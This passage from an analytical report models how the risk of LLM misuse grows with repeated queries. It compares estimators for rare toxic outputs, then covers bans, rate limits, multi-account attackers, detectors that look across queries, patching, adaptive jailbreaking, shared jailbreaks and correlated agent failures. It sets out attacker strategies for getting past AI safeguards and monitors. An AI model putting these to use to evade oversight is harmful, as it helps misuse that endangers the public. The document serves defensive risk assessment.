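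They tested this on another prompt for the story-writing model, where plain sampling gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000 for a toxic story. They ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The table gives probabilities per 100,000 stories. The last column is the number of samples plain sampling would need for the same precision, divided by the number the method used.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Saving |
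| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.2 |
| Method of *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.6 |

Liu and colleagues don't report a saving for the last row, but the calculation that reproduces their other figures gives 0.6, which is worse than plain sampling. The method's own tests showed a 10- to 20-fold saving, but with a different model, kind of failure and number of samples, so the savings from one test may not carry over to another.

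Even the best version reduced the number of samples needed by only about half, and the error in a single run was typically larger than the probability being estimated. Its average looks accurate because it combines 40 runs, which total more than 570,000 samples. The reference value is no more certain, since it is based on about 13 toxic stories among a million.

The second test used harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run. For three kinds of request, the weighted ensemble's average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for the steering method. These averages cover only five runs. The failures also weren't very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. At 3.8%, 1,024 plain samples would contain about 39 failures and give a standard error of about 16% of the true probability, so there was little to gain from a cleverer method.

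The weighted ensemble's advantage was clearest when the definition of failure changed. In the test where the substitute-based methods fell about 60% short, the three versions of the ensemble that used activations and then the score were within 3% of the reference at every lowered threshold, although they were off by 2 to 14% at the original threshold. The ensemble's samples all come from the real model, so they include milder toxic stories as well as extreme ones.

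Outside testers of commercial systems usually can't use activations because they don't have access to the model's internals. They could group replies by the judge's score alone, but in the story test this took more samples than plain sampling. They would also need a service that lets them pause a reply and continue it several times from the same point.

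## When further queries add less risk, or more, than the formula says

Under the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, an attacker with any chance of success per attempt eventually succeeds, as long as the attempts can continue and nothing changes between them. Neither condition is safe to assume on a commercial service. The company can slow a user down, close the account or fix the weakness, while the attacker can open new accounts, learn from failures and share what works.

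### Success before a ban

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and, independently, leads to a ban with probability d. The attacker needs and gets another try only if the last one brought neither a success nor a ban, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding the chances of a first success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

p + p(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − p)²(1 − d)² + … = p/(p + d − pd)

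With p = 1% and d = 10%, the chance of success before the ban is about 9%, however many attempts the user plans, because the account lasts only ten attempts on average. Without bans, the chance would be 63% after 100 attempts and nearly 100% after 1,000.

Using more accounts raises the chance of success. If each account has a chance s of succeeding before its ban, the chance that at least one of K independent accounts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^K, which is the basic formula with accounts in place of queries. The table shows the result for p = 1%.

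| Chance of a ban per attempt (d) | 1 account | 10 accounts | 25 accounts | 100 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10% | 9% | 62% | 91% | ~100% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 39% | 86% |

Bans are much better at stopping requests that rarely succeed than those that often do. With d = 10%, a request with p = 30% succeeds 81% of the time on a single account, while one with p = 0.1% succeeds 1% of the time. In the earlier Beta(0.4, 4) example, where at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds for 89% of requests, a single account with the same d would succeed on about 34%.

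A company can't simply raise d, because detectors also flag innocent users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of classifiers at Anthropic that flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That rate is low for a filter that only blocks a reply. But if every flag led to a ban and false alarms occurred at random, someone who sends 25 messages a week would have a 48% chance of losing their account within a year.

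Services therefore tend to wait for repeated flags. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a hypothetical developer first suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warns them and finally bans them. Waiting until the third flag to ban an attacker, instead of banning on the first, gives them the same advantage as having three accounts. In the example, this raises their chance of success from 9% to 25%.

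Companies close accounts in large numbers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. Anthropic had reported 1.45 million for the previous six months, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave 690,000 for the first half of 2025. We can't calculate d from these figures, because nobody outside the company knows how many attackers it missed. Many of the bans may also be unrelated to dangerous requests, because the 2026 count includes breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries. Users appealed 398,000 of the latest bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans.

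### Rate limits and the supply of accounts

A rate limit caps the number of attempts in a given time. *SafeKeeper* (2017), which describes a system for protecting website passwords, gives the example of 144 password attempts per account in each 24-hour period. If a language model had the same cap and p were one in 10,000, an attacker who used every attempt would have a 1.4% chance of succeeding on the first day and a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. The cap only delays the attacker, which is useful if the company uses the time to find the attacker or fix the weakness.

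The cap on password guesses applies to the account under attack, so a thief with a thousand computers still gets 144 guesses a day at any one password. A chatbot's cap usually applies to the attacker's account, so an attacker with ten accounts gets ten times as many attempts.

The best public evidence on how many accounts an attacker can get comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes competitors who used Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. Most of the requests would have looked harmless one at a time, so each was probably far less likely to lead to a ban than a request about weapons.

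One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced the ones that Anthropic banned. With 20,000 independent accounts, an attacker would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once if each account had a one-in-10,000 chance.

Few individuals could run such a network, and the accounts are independent only until the company connects them. Anthropic connected many of them, in some cases to particular researchers, and has built tools to find coordinated accounts. If banning one account exposes all the others, 25 accounts help the attacker little more than one would, and the attacker's chance in the example falls from 91% to about 9%.

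Attackers can also go to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption and seemed to be using other developers' models as well. Each company then sees only part of the activity, and the attacker can choose the service with the highest p. Companies counter this by sharing leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian scam group that started with information from WhatsApp.

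### Detectors that look across queries

A detector that judges one message at a time has roughly the same chance of catching the attacker at every attempt. If it also uses earlier messages, that chance can rise as attempts accumulate. Suppose p is 1% and d starts at 1%. If d stays there, one account has a 50% chance of success. If d rises by one percentage point with every attempt, the chance of success is about 11%.

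*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares the two kinds of monitor on harmful tasks that users had spread over several requests. Seeing the whole history helped all nine models that ran both versions. For a Gemma model, the probability that the monitor scored a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one rose from 0.909 to 0.961, so the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 9% to 4%. Across the nine models, the probability rose by between 0.033 and 0.089. The harmful requests came from the same collection in which earlier researchers had found the effect, so the result confirms its direction more than its size.

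An earlier test, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also found that many existing defences were poor at detecting harmful patterns spread across queries, while detectors that kept track of earlier queries showed promise. These tests don't measure how often deployed services catch real attackers. Detection across queries also depends on knowing which requests are related. If the history is tied to a single account, a banned attacker can open another and start with a clean record.

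### Fixing the weakness after the first success

The formula keeps p constant, but a developer who notices a successful attack can lower it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), the two defences that learned fastest cut the success rate of known attack strategies more than 15-fold after seeing a single example of each. If p had been 1%, a 15-fold cut would lower the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 63% to about 6%. The defences also reduced the success rate of variants they had not seen, but refusals of harmless queries generally increased.

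Clymer and colleagues build patching into their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. Their hypothetical developer updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours, pays people who report jailbreaks, and has a month to correct a deployment that is becoming too dangerous. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that works on practically any request. In the simulation, risk takes three months to cross the limit, so the developer's month is enough time to respond. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the three-month figure depends on their assumption that attackers need weeks or months of help.

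A real case from June 2026 was more abrupt. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone until July 1. Because the public couldn't query the model for those 19 days, there were no new public failures.

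Anthropic has since trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. A persistent attacker could still get through, but Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help, and anyone who kept retrying would also risk a ban.

None of this works for open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users who run a model on their own computers can switch off its monitors, and that the developer can't patch their copies. There are also no bans or rate limits, so an attacker can make as many attempts as the hardware allows.

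### Learning from refusals

Attempts are not independent when someone changes tactics after each failure. Suppose p starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt. The chance of success within 50 attempts is 73%, compared with 5% if p stays at 0.1%.

Learning can help an attacker who sees only whether each request went through. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 91 tasks in which an attacker who learned from those decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, against 47.2% for one with a fixed plan. The researchers conclude that defences need something extra, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new ones. The attacker in the experiment could keep getting new identities, so these rates don't apply to a service where accounts are scarce.

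For skilled attackers, hours of work may be a better measure than the number of queries. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, but the time experts needed to jailbreak a system for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. Progress is uneven across types of misuse, and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. It also finds only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks.

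### One discovery, many users

Sharing a weakness or an attack can shorten the time other attackers need. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, the expert needed only 10 minutes to attack the earlier system because its weakness was already public, whereas the attack on the later system had to be new. Institute staff expect that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack, but a novice who can copy one avoids that work.

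Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of finding a working attack. On average ten succeed, and the chance that at least one does is practically 100%. If the first to succeed publishes the method and it works for everyone, the number of successes rises from about ten to 1,000, while the chance of at least one stays the same. Even if the published method worked only about 20% of the time, like the prompts that Hughes and colleagues reused, most of the 1,000 would succeed within a few tries.

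A low failure rate per query can therefore hide a serious failure. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in successive versions of its classifiers. It counted a serious bypass when one method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 such bypasses in 695,000 queries for the oldest version (about one in 53,000), 2 in 226,000 for the next (about one in 113,000), and 5 in 569,000 for a later version that uses less compute (about one in 114,000).

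The drop from the first rate to the second could be luck, since a system as weak as the oldest would produce two or fewer bypasses in 226,000 queries about one time in five. More important, whoever finds a bypass can reuse the method on other questions, and for the next person who uses it, p is no longer one in 100,000. On the last and strongest version, 1,700 hours of testing produced no method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the bounty programme had used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the previous version.

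Copies of a model have the same flaws, so they can fail together even if nobody shares an attack. Suppose 1,000 companies run the same AI agent and all receive the same unusual document. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of failing, about ten would fail, and almost never more than 50. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw this document always triggers. The expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no agents fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

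When agents share a flaw, the chance that at least one fails is lower than if they failed independently at the same rate, but many can fail at once, which would almost never happen if their failures were independent. A company that has a second copy of the same model check the first gets little protection from this kind of failure.

### Why a harmful output may do no harm

Most of the success rates in these experiments count outputs with harmful content, even though such outputs can be useless in practice. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with a request doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

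Attacks that get past a model's safeguards can also make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on an ordinary set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. But the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

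Errors matter more when a plan needs many correct answers in a row. If a plan needs eight correct answers and each is right 74.2% of the time, the whole plan is right 9% of the time. If each is right only 49% of the time, that falls to 0.3%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the attacker can't spot and correct them.

Retries remove much of this protection if the attacker can recognise a good answer. Suppose each of eight steps has a 5% chance of success per attempt. The chance that all eight succeed is about 4 in 100 billion with one attempt at each step, but 95% with 100 attempts at each. An attacker who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gains nothing from the extra attempts. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in 2026, therefore gives a lower capability score when a technique yields many outputs and only an expert could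 pick out the ones that work. An outline of the same scale also gives a lower ease-of-use score to jailbreaks that take many retries.

Clymer and colleagues convert the need for many answers into added time. Suppose someone needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so they would need 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards for all 100 takes another 60 days, the total is 80 days. The added risk then depends on how many people would spend 80 days on the attempt. Their plan treats bans the same way, adding the estimated time it takes to get a new account.

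Further queries also add less risk when the information is available elsewhere. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software weaknesses that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack on one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic was assessing a failure in its own product, but it named the models, so others can test them. The draft scale applies the same reasoning to Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

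OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and that attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster. This also suggests that much misuse added little new capability. However, the report covers only misuse that OpenAI detected and reported, and later models can do more.

### When one success is enough

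These reasons for doubt are weakest where a single correct answer could do most of the damage. Anthropic's draft scale makes an exception for this case, so one output alone can justify a higher rating even if the jailbreak is narrow or rarely works. An example is an output that reveals a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

Patching and bans also help less. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that happen quickly. Banning a user after a successful request prevents later attempts, but the user still has the answer. A classifier that blocks the answer before the user sees it helps more.

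For such a harm, the ban formula gives a rough limit on p. When p is much smaller than d, each account's chance of succeeding before it is banned is about p/d. Suppose an attacker has 20,000 independent accounts and each attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a ban. To keep the total chance of success below 1%, p has to be below about one in 20 million. If the company can connect the accounts and ban them all after the first detection, and the attacker uses them one at a time, p only has to be below about one in 1,000.
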